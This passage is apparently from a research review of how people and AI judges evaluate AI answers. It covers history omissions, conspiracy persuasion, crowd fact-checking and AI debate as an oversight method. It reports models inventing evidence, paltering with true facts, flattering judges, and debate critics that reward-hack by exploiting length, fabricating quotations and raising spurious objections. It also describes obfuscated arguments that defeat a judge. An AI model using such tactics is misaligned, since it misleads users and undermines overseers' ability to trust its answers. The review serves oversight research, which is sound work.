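| 2 | Omits or softens the worst facts | 54.5% | 6.3% |
| 3 | Treats both versions as equally valid | 28.5% | 3.3% |
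| 4 | Admits the main facts, with hedging or small errors | 16.2% | 1.9% |

Across the five models, 10.6% to 31.6% of answers failed the first test. Answers that endorsed the distorted version outright made up only 0.8% to 4.2% of these failures, or roughly 0.1% to 1.3% of all answers. Softening and false balance together made up 72% to 86% of the failures.

Invented facts are easier to catch than omissions. When the prompt asked for a museum label about a serious Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model described a dam breach that swept away villages. In the real accident, a waste tank exploded at Kyshtym and spread radiation across the Urals. A single search would expose the mistake. A softened answer contains no wrong name or date to search for, so a rater has to know about the event already or read another account of it to notice what is missing. Every AI reviewer in Litvak's test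 on psychology papers also failed to catch omissions.

By format, social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches failed most often, while fact checks and textbook passages were among those that failed least. Short and ceremonial texts leave more out, so a rater must supply more from memory.

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* suggests two reasons why models might sanitise history. They are built to predict likely text, which favours the majority's account, and developers' guardrails against hateful content can stop them from discussing historical violence. Raters who prefer milder wording could also train models to sanitise history, though this is conjecture.

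These failure rates are rough. One AI judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers and another failed 28%. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts, and the models were smaller than the best available. Five people who marked a sample of 30 answers agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of the disagreement probably arises because people can reasonably differ over how much an account may leave out before it misleads.

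The models did much worse when the prompt asked for the distorted version, failing the first test in 81% to 97% of cases. Someone who requests such an account will presumably be pleased to get it, so their approval would reward the distortion, as it does with other kinds of sycophancy.

### How framing affects readers

Readers' opinions can shift even when a summary is accurate. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. All participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to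 5 (extremely liberal).

The average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary ones. It was 3.67 when GPT-4o was prompted to adopt a liberal perspective and 3.36 with a conservative one. These shifts are small, and the difference between Wikipedia and ordinary GPT-4o doesn't show that GPT-4o's summaries were worse, since Wikipedia's also reflect choices about what to emphasise.

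The liberal framing moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by about the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. This is the more worrying result for training, because recruiting raters with varied politics, an obvious remedy for political bias, can't cancel a shift that all the groups share. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives, so a varied group of raters might do more to offset it.

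None of this gives a false acceptance rate for history. Ortu and colleagues measured what models write, and Shu and colleagues measured readers' opinions on issues that have no correct answer. There are few direct measurements of how people judge AI answers about history, and these are small or informal. In 2023 the American Historical Association described an exercise in which history students criticised a ChatGPT essay on Frederick Douglass, which gave the outlines but lacked detail. Such an exercise can show what students notice, but not how often they miss errors.

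*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) suggests where models' errors in history may be. It compared leading models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on tasks based on the Chinese imperial examinations. The models were competitive at historical reasoning and essay writing, but on factual questions and the meaning of terms they were far behind historians who could use reference works. A rater reading such an essay would see a competent argument and would need a reference work to find the mistakes in its details.

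### Subject knowledge and checking skill

Historians are plausible raters for such answers because they are trained largely to ask who wrote a document and why. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, tested how well this training carries over to the web. They watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud.

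In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two organisations of American children's doctors, and they could use the whole internet. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group, with an estimated 200 to 500 members, that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as at particular risk.

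All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College. Fact-checkers averaged 2 on a 0-to-2 scale of how well they had understood what the College was, while historians averaged 0.7 and students 0.16.

The fact-checkers did better by leaving the page early, after an average of 32 seconds, and opening new browser tabs to find out what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this method lateral reading. One fact-checker left after eight seconds to read about the group's origins. On returning, this fact-checker realised that the advice about not singling out groups referred to gay pupils, and said the article alone would never have revealed this.

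Most of the historians stayed on the site and read closely. Seven of the ten commented on the article's references, and several said these made them trust it more. Students also mentioned the abstract, the official-looking logo and the lack of advertisements. A language model can imitate all of these features.

Another task used a website about the minimum wage that seemed to belong to a neutral research institute. A public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries had created both. Every fact-checker discovered this, compared with six of the ten historians and 40% of the students. One historian searched for the site's backers but typed its name in a way that returned only the organisation's own pages, then went back to assessing its research.

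The groups were small and the topics were not historical, so the experiment doesn't show how historians judge claims in their own field. It also measured whether people understood who was behind a website, not whether they could spot a false statement, and an organisation with an agenda can still be right. But it does show that analysing documents and checking an unfamiliar source are different skills. A developer who hires historians to rate answers will get raters who know more history but may not look things up.

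Checking can be taught, though. Two of the historians already worked much like the fact-checkers. Students in an online college nutrition course read laterally more often after Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added lessons on lateral reading. Mah, in *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, adapts the method for school pupils using chatbots, because a chatbot's answer has no organisation behind it whose funding or history would reveal its slant on the subject. A rater has to investigate the claims instead, and comparing the answer with an independent account of the same event is also the best way to find out what it omits.

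### Conspiracy theories

Documents help less with conspiracy theories, because a believer can treat a missing or contrary document as part of the cover-up. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the model argued for or against a theory the participant named. The researchers kept only people whose confidence in their theory was between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. An automatic fact check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

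| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
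| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

In the first experiment, average belief started at 55. It rose to about 69 when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell to about 43 when the model argued against it. Changes of this size are enough to sway an undecided rater in either direction. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

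People were, however, more likely to change their minds drastically when the model argued for the truth. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Participants also rated the model, which is the closest these experiments come to measuring approval. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also found it more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and no more biased. If these ratings had been used as the reward, training would have favoured the misleading conversations.

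Costello and colleagues suggest that the ratings differed because participants already found the theory partly credible, so a model that promoted it agreed with them, while one that debunked it challenged their judgement. The differences were modest, and each participant heard only one side. A rater who saw both arguments together might judge them differently.

A short instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by about 60%, while the model remained about as good at debunking. Part of the effect came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14 points.

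In the other conversations, the model still had 64% of the standard model's effect, although few of its claims were false. It could select suggestive facts, leave out the context that explained them, and arrange true statements to imply a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. It is the same problem as omission in history, and it means that rewarding accurate sentences would not guarantee an accurate answer.

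Some models resist such instructions without being told to be accurate. GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in most conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied. Of these three, Claude raised belief the most but had the smallest share of false claims, which is further evidence that a model doesn't need many falsehoods to mislead.

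Correction reversed the damage in the first experiment. The researchers told people afterwards that the model might have deceived them, and a second model rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant worried about chemicals from aircraft went from 99% to 10%. Raters in ordinary training get no such correction before they judge an answer, and rebutting false claims would help less if the first model had misled them with true ones.

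### When AI conversations reduce false beliefs

The same ability to persuade can also do good. Earlier research found that conversations with a model can durably reduce belief in long-standing conspiracy theories, about which there is plenty of evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested whether this also works when little evidence is available in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). They ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

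The participants were 1,514 Americans who already suspected a conspiracy. Belief in the theory they described fell about 7 points more among those who discussed it with the model than among those who discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Discussing the theory also reduced belief about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts.

After the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on urging caution and recommending credible sources. This advice was sensible, but it would lower belief in a true theory as well as a false one. In the terms used for raters, the advice might reduce false acceptances by increasing false rejections. The experiments can't separate these effects because every participant in the debunking group heard the case against a conspiracy.

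The evidence on whether people became more careful in general is mixed. Two months later, participants who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the model were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But participants who had discussed Kirk's death with the model were no less likely than the others in that experiment to suspect a conspiracy behind a later attack on a church in Michigan.

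The evidence that AI can correct false beliefs is compatible with the evidence that it can create them, because in both sets of experiments the researchers chose which side the model took. When a model is trained on approval, nobody assigns it the true side, and what raters reward helps determine which side it takes.

### Persuasion and the number of facts

Many political opinions can't be judged correct or incorrect, but the factual claims that people use to support them often can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied both in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In experiments with 76,977 participants, AI models tried to persuade British adults to take a particular position on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. They also used an AI system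 to check the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample of claims, the system's scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

The models followed one of several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or providing plenty of facts and evidence. Providing facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions tested.

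However, the additional claims were often wrong. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Telling it to use facts therefore produced at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two under other strategies. A rater with time to check three claims would leave most of the inaccurate ones unchecked.

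Falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not clearly more persuasive either. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) says that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. This is more likely to be because a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones than because lies work better than facts. Listeners probably can't tell the difference during the conversation.

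Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a Llama model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The selection process did not change the Llama model itself, and it used predicted opinion change, which is not the same as approval.

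When the researchers instead trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points, but persuasion did not reliably improve. Ordinary commercial development can change accuracy more than either experiment did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show why.

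A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. By then, any inaccurate claims that had contributed to the change were much harder to trace, because people often remember a conclusion better than the reasons they heard for it.

### Crowds as fact-checkers

If individual raters can't check enough claims, a group might do better. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) describes an experiment in which about 600 American online workers judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Professional fact-checkers' existing verdicts served as the ground truth. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales, with 3, 6 and 101 levels. They had to support each judgment with a web page, found through a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' verdicts.

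Individual workers judged the statements poorly. They leaned towards "true", although the sample contained equal numbers of statements at each level of truth, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance. But the average of ten ratings separated broadly true statements from broadly false ones fairly well. Averaging removes much of the random error, and a shared bias towards "true" matters less for ranking statements than for approving or rejecting them.

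In the experiment, averaging the workers' ratings gave better results than taking the most common rating, which tended to overrate the truth of statements. For example, if ten workers rate a false statement 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5 on a scale from 0 (a lie) to 5 (true), the most common rating is 5, but the average is 2.4, near the middle of the scale.

The crowd had much more trouble with statements that were partly true. PolitiFact, the American fact-checking organisation that supplied two thirds of the statements, uses "half true" for statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details or context. The crowd's weakness here is serious because a model that misleads by omission will produce statements of this kind.

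Even with clearer cases, the crowd's success may depend partly on professional fact-checkers. The search engine hid pages from the two organisations whose verdicts Soprano used, but 8% to 9% of the pages workers cited came from another fact-checking site. There may be no such page for a new claim in an AI answer. About half of the workers who started the task abandoned it, and others failed its quality checks, so those who finished were probably more careful than average.

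The makeup of a crowd matters as well as its size. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research in which small, politically balanced groups matched professional fact-checkers on contested news. The paper is about Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users add notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The system publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This requirement filters out notes that please only one side, but not mistakes that both sides accept.

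Ratings of "helpful" are a form of approval, and they seem to respond to evidence. In one analysis cited in *Two Fault Lines*, notes that linked to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of being rated helpful, equivalent to a 70% chance instead of 50%. Notes that linked to strongly partisan sources had lower odds. But in a simulation, the system suppressed many helpful notes, and a small coordinated group could influence which ones appeared.

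Other researchers cited in the paper propose giving more weight to raters who have proved reliable than to those who agree with the majority. Developers could identify reliable raters by including questions whose answers they already know. This would find people who are good at checking dates, votes and quotations. It would be harder to find people who can tell when an accurate account leaves out too much, because developers would first have to agree on what it should include.

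## Debate: when an opposing argument helps the judge

Raters often approve wrong answers because they don't suspect a mistake or don't know where to look for one. In debate, a second AI system looks for the mistakes, and each system earns reward by convincing the judge. A model that expects a capable opponent should do best by telling the truth, even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

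Debate helps the judge only if a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which may hold for some questions but not others. Suppose a model's answer is that a program can sort any list, but the program crashes when the list is empty. The opponent can point this out, and the judge can run the program on an empty list and see that the answer is wrong. If the answer is instead that a tax cut will raise employment within ten years, the opponent may have excellent objections, but the judge can't confirm them and may side with whoever sounds better.

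Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, assigning the adviser the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. If a is the share of cases in which the judge ends up with the right answer, then in both procedures

$$\text{discrimination} = 2a - 1$$

In a debate between a right and a wrong answer, the judge approves the right one at rate a and the wrong one at rate 1 − a, so discrimination, the difference between these rates, is 2a − 1. The same formula holds in consultancy, where a is the average of 1 − m and 1 − f. A judge who is right 75% of the time has a discrimination of 0.5. Consultancy is fairly easy to beat because the adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time, so it also matters whether judges do better with a debate than on their own.

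### Hidden texts and verified quotations

Many of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about long texts that the debaters know and the judge does not. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not help judges choose. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

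*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with more skilled debaters and longer exchanges. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debating team. Debaters could quote short passages from a science fiction story, and the software marked these quotations as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer, although debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

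The wrong verdicts suggest why skill matters. In 46% of those after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of those after human consultancies, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which a better consultant would do more often.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with AI debaters and human judges. People were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing. With an AI judge, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. If this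 held generally, developers could get more truthful answers by rewarding debaters for winning the judge's approval, even without an answer key.

But the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant passages, with each side supplying what the other would have left out, rather than by arguing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that in Khan and colleagues' results, AI judges did better with the verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate did not help.

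*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects more directly by also testing a judge who hears two consultants argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. On easy questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. So hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of the improvement on easy questions and more than half on hard ones.

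Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings where debaters can present verified evidence. Without the marked quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who had never read the original would not be able to tell it was false.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

People rating AI answers can often see all the relevant material but lack the skill to assess it. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared questions about a text hidden from the judge but visible to the debaters with questions where both had the same information. They used nine sets of two-option questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four models of varying strength as judges.

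| Kind of question | Examples | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | Stories, Wikipedia articles, explanations of science problems | Better | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Everything visible | Mathematics and code, logic, general knowledge, graduate science | Better | Slightly better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, worse for the weakest and strongest judges |
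| Text with images | College-level questions | Better | No clear difference |

The mathematics questions also involved code, since the judge had to choose between two short programs written to solve a word problem. Kenton and colleagues tested for significance only within the broad groups, so their results don't establish whether debate works better in mathematics than in logic or science.

The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so debate gave it more text that could mislead it but no help from a more capable model. The two judges of middling strength come closest to a rater supervising a somewhat better model, and they gained little or nothing from debate. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in every case, but mostly because consultancy made them less accurate.

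Transcripts of the strongest judge's mistakes suggest two ways debate can fail. On logic puzzles, 11 of 12 wrong verdicts came from the judge's own faulty reasoning. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge did not recognise it. On general questions that invite common misconceptions, 6 of 12 errors arose because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the interpretation that suited its answer.

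Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary training, where the model's errors are unprompted. Judges who heard only this model were about as convinced when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also some of the right ones. On questions where the judge could see all the information, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, so there were about five right choices that judges could mistakenly reject for every wrong one they could catch. This explains why judges were no more accurate overall with an opponent, even though they approved fewer errors.

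### Claims people already have opinions about

Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, raters outside the laboratory usually have prior views on what they are judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued the cases, with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions.

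Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. During the consultancy sessions, people's agreement with the position the consultant defended rose from 62% to 84% when that position was correct and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. Because approval rose by more than 20 percentage points in both cases, discrimination stayed at roughly 0.2. With debate, the false acceptance rate f fell from 0.37 to 0.30 and discrimination rose from 0.26 to 0.40.

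People with mainstream views benefited most from debate, because consultancy did them the most harm. They accepted 71% of the consultant's false positions, while the sceptics accepted 53%. With debate, both groups improved by about seven points. Debate didn't simply confirm what each group believed, which is encouraging, but each group had only 34 people. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, though only with AI judges.

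Carro and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They assigned each of 507 people to one of several procedures. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while with consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

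The debate figures fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before reading the debate and 53 were right after. With two options, simply guessing again would have raised accuracy from 41% to about 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. A second group provides stronger evidence that debate helps. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate, before they discussed it with other participants. Together, the two groups were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, which would rarely happen by guessing.

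Discussion then added nothing, but combining separate verdicts may help. When the researchers grouped individual judgments and weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The most confident judgments were also more reliable, with 75% correct among those rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence, though these made up only 28% of all judgments.

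The table brings together the human experiments.

| Experiment | Questions | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate | Discrimination after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 0.68 |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% | 0.76 |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 61–63% | 60% | 70% | 0.40 |
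| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 41–51% | 49% | 58% | 0.15 |

Debate did best where judges could trust the quotations completely and worst where they had only the debaters' claims to rely on. Other differences could also contribute, such as the debaters' skill, the length of the debates and the judges' experience. For example, Khan and colleagues trained and tested their judges first, while Carro and colleagues' participants each judged a single case.

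### AI judges of the same debates

Most of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments did not improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the other leading models showed no significant change, including Claude Sonnet 4, whose fall from 85.3% to 78.9% could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate, and it exposed them to arguments for the false side that they would not otherwise have seen. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false view of each topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured its assigned view slightly more, whether that view was true or false. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth in both cases, but it was still wrong about 80%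 of the time when it had started with the false view.

Letting AI judges confer created another problem when the panel consisted of copies of one model. Judges in the minority switched to the majority's verdict more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. On panels of seven drawn from several models, judges in the minority switched more often when they had been wrong, and discussion improved the panels' accuracy. Copies of one model probably share too many errors to correct each other.

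### Rhetoric in a detective story

Debaters can also try to win by manipulating the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The models could interpret the facts but were told not to invent any. The team then rewrote only one side's speeches to use one of four techniques: repeating an early framing of the case, adding length, using professional jargon, or reasoning fallaciously.

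Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the wrong side uses them, accuracy falls by about 8.6 points and discrimination by about 0.17, nearly as much as debate gained over consultancy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically reliable on its own.

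Before the experiment, the team kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way, and they rewrote the others until they met this test. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of arbitrary rhetoric. But training also selects whatever moves the judge, and far more intensively, so the filtering makes the experiment more relevant to training. Both debaters can learn the same tricks in training, though, and the effects might cancel out. Liu and colleagues tested only debates in which one side used the tricks.

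Only about 30% of people correctly identified the side that was using a manipulation technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

The debates were not very informative even apart from the manipulation. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, or about 52% on average, which is close to guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could equally come from the stories. In other experiments, Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect of order with AI judges, while Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker.

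As in the QuALITY experiments, both sides had access to every fact in these stories, but solving them requires fitting the facts together, and no single quotation is enough. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, and some stories may have had better physical evidence, but it would still make sense to test whether telling judges to look for such evidence helps.

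### Being wrong without lying

A model may believe the wrong answer it defends, and Jones and colleagues suspected that models argue better for the answers they would give anyway. Carro, Mester and colleagues examined this with 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions that have no correct answer. They established which side each model consistently favoured, then had the models debate both sides. Models were more persuasive when defending the side they favoured. If the same holds for factual questions, debate gives an advantage to whatever the debaters believe, which helps the judge find the truth only to the extent that those beliefs are correct. Copies of one model will usually share a mistake, so the copy told to oppose it will be arguing against its own belief.

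The models didn't always use this advantage. When they could choose a side and knew the judge was supposed to hold the opposite view, they tended to choose the judge's side. So an opponent doesn't remove the incentive for sycophancy if both debaters can guess what the judge wants to hear.

### Flaws that nobody can point to

Debate can fail even when the judge is careful, unbiased and willing to check anything, if the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, after running practice debates between people.

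People can't check a long argument in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation short enough for an AI system to carry out may become impossibly long when written in steps a person can judge. In a debate, one debater therefore breaks the argument into parts, and the opponent picks one to challenge. The first debater breaks that part down further, and the process repeats until they reach a claim the judge can check. The judge sees only one path through the argument. This works if the opponent can tell which part is wrong.

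A dishonest debater can choose parts that make this impossible. Let N be the product of two secret prime numbers, each 500 digits long. The debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into 100 ranges, and says that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. The opponent knows that one is false, because standard tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But it has no practical way to find the factor, so it can only guess which range to challenge. It will guess wrong 99 times out of 100, and the judge will then see the dishonest debater survive the challenge.

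In this example, the opponent could win by showing the judge the result of the standard test. Debate can fail on questions without such a shortcut. The judge can't just believe an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. According to AISI, the dishonest strategy takes little computation, while answering it can require the honest side to solve a much harder problem.

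*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy in which the opponent estimates the probability that each part is true instead of picking one to attack. In the example, it would say that each of the 100 claims is 99% likely to be true. The dishonest debater can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, because it can't tell the false claim from the others. But a 1% chance of error in each of 100 claims adds up to one expected error, so the judge has no reason to accept the argument as a whole. The paper proves that a version of this works under certain mathematical assumptions. Theorists are still refining such rules, most recently in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). None of the experiments described here used them.

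The experiments also provide little evidence about how often obfuscation happens, because their questions were short. Obfuscation is most likely in long chains of reasoning, such as a research proof, a forecast built on a large model of the economy, or a safety argument for a complicated system. A proof in Lean avoids this problem because Lean checks every step, so nobody has to guess which one to challenge.

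### Training models to debate

All of these experiments used debate to help a judge decide, but debate was originally meant for training models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes the most direct test of this so far, which researchers at Google DeepMind ran in 2026 on competition-style mathematics. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve problems, as the generator, and to write short attacks on the solutions, as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the attack, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

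They compared this with two simpler kinds of training. In one, the judge saw only the solution, and in the other, a program rewarded correct final answers.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 points, a small absolute improvement but about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between ordinary AI feedback and the verifiable reward. The team attached more importance to the critic's effect on stability. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts gradually stopped tracking the truth and accuracy fell from its peak, whereas both stayed stable for much longer with one. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

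However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won nearly every time. The researchers therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge. One drawback of the limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

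Even with limits, the critic learned to pick at the wording of problems as well as to point out real gaps. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic often made up quotations or falsely accused the generator of misreading the question. Letting the generator reply raised accuracy under the weakened judge almost to the level reached under the normal judge with one critique. Replies made no difference under the normal judge.

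Another experiment bears on the claim that lies are easy to expose. The researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was. The critic was slow to learn to do this, although in a separate test it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well. So a critic can identify a wrong answer and still fail to persuade a weaker judge.

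The result may also depend on how hard the problems are. The paper describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) on easier mathematics, in which debate training made answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Nobody has yet shown that debate training works in a subject without an answer key.

### What makes a critic useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the critic could agree or disagree with that answer. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that had proposed the answer.

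The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights its performance on right and wrong answers equally. It also shows how often the judge had checked the answer itself when it reached a correct verdict.

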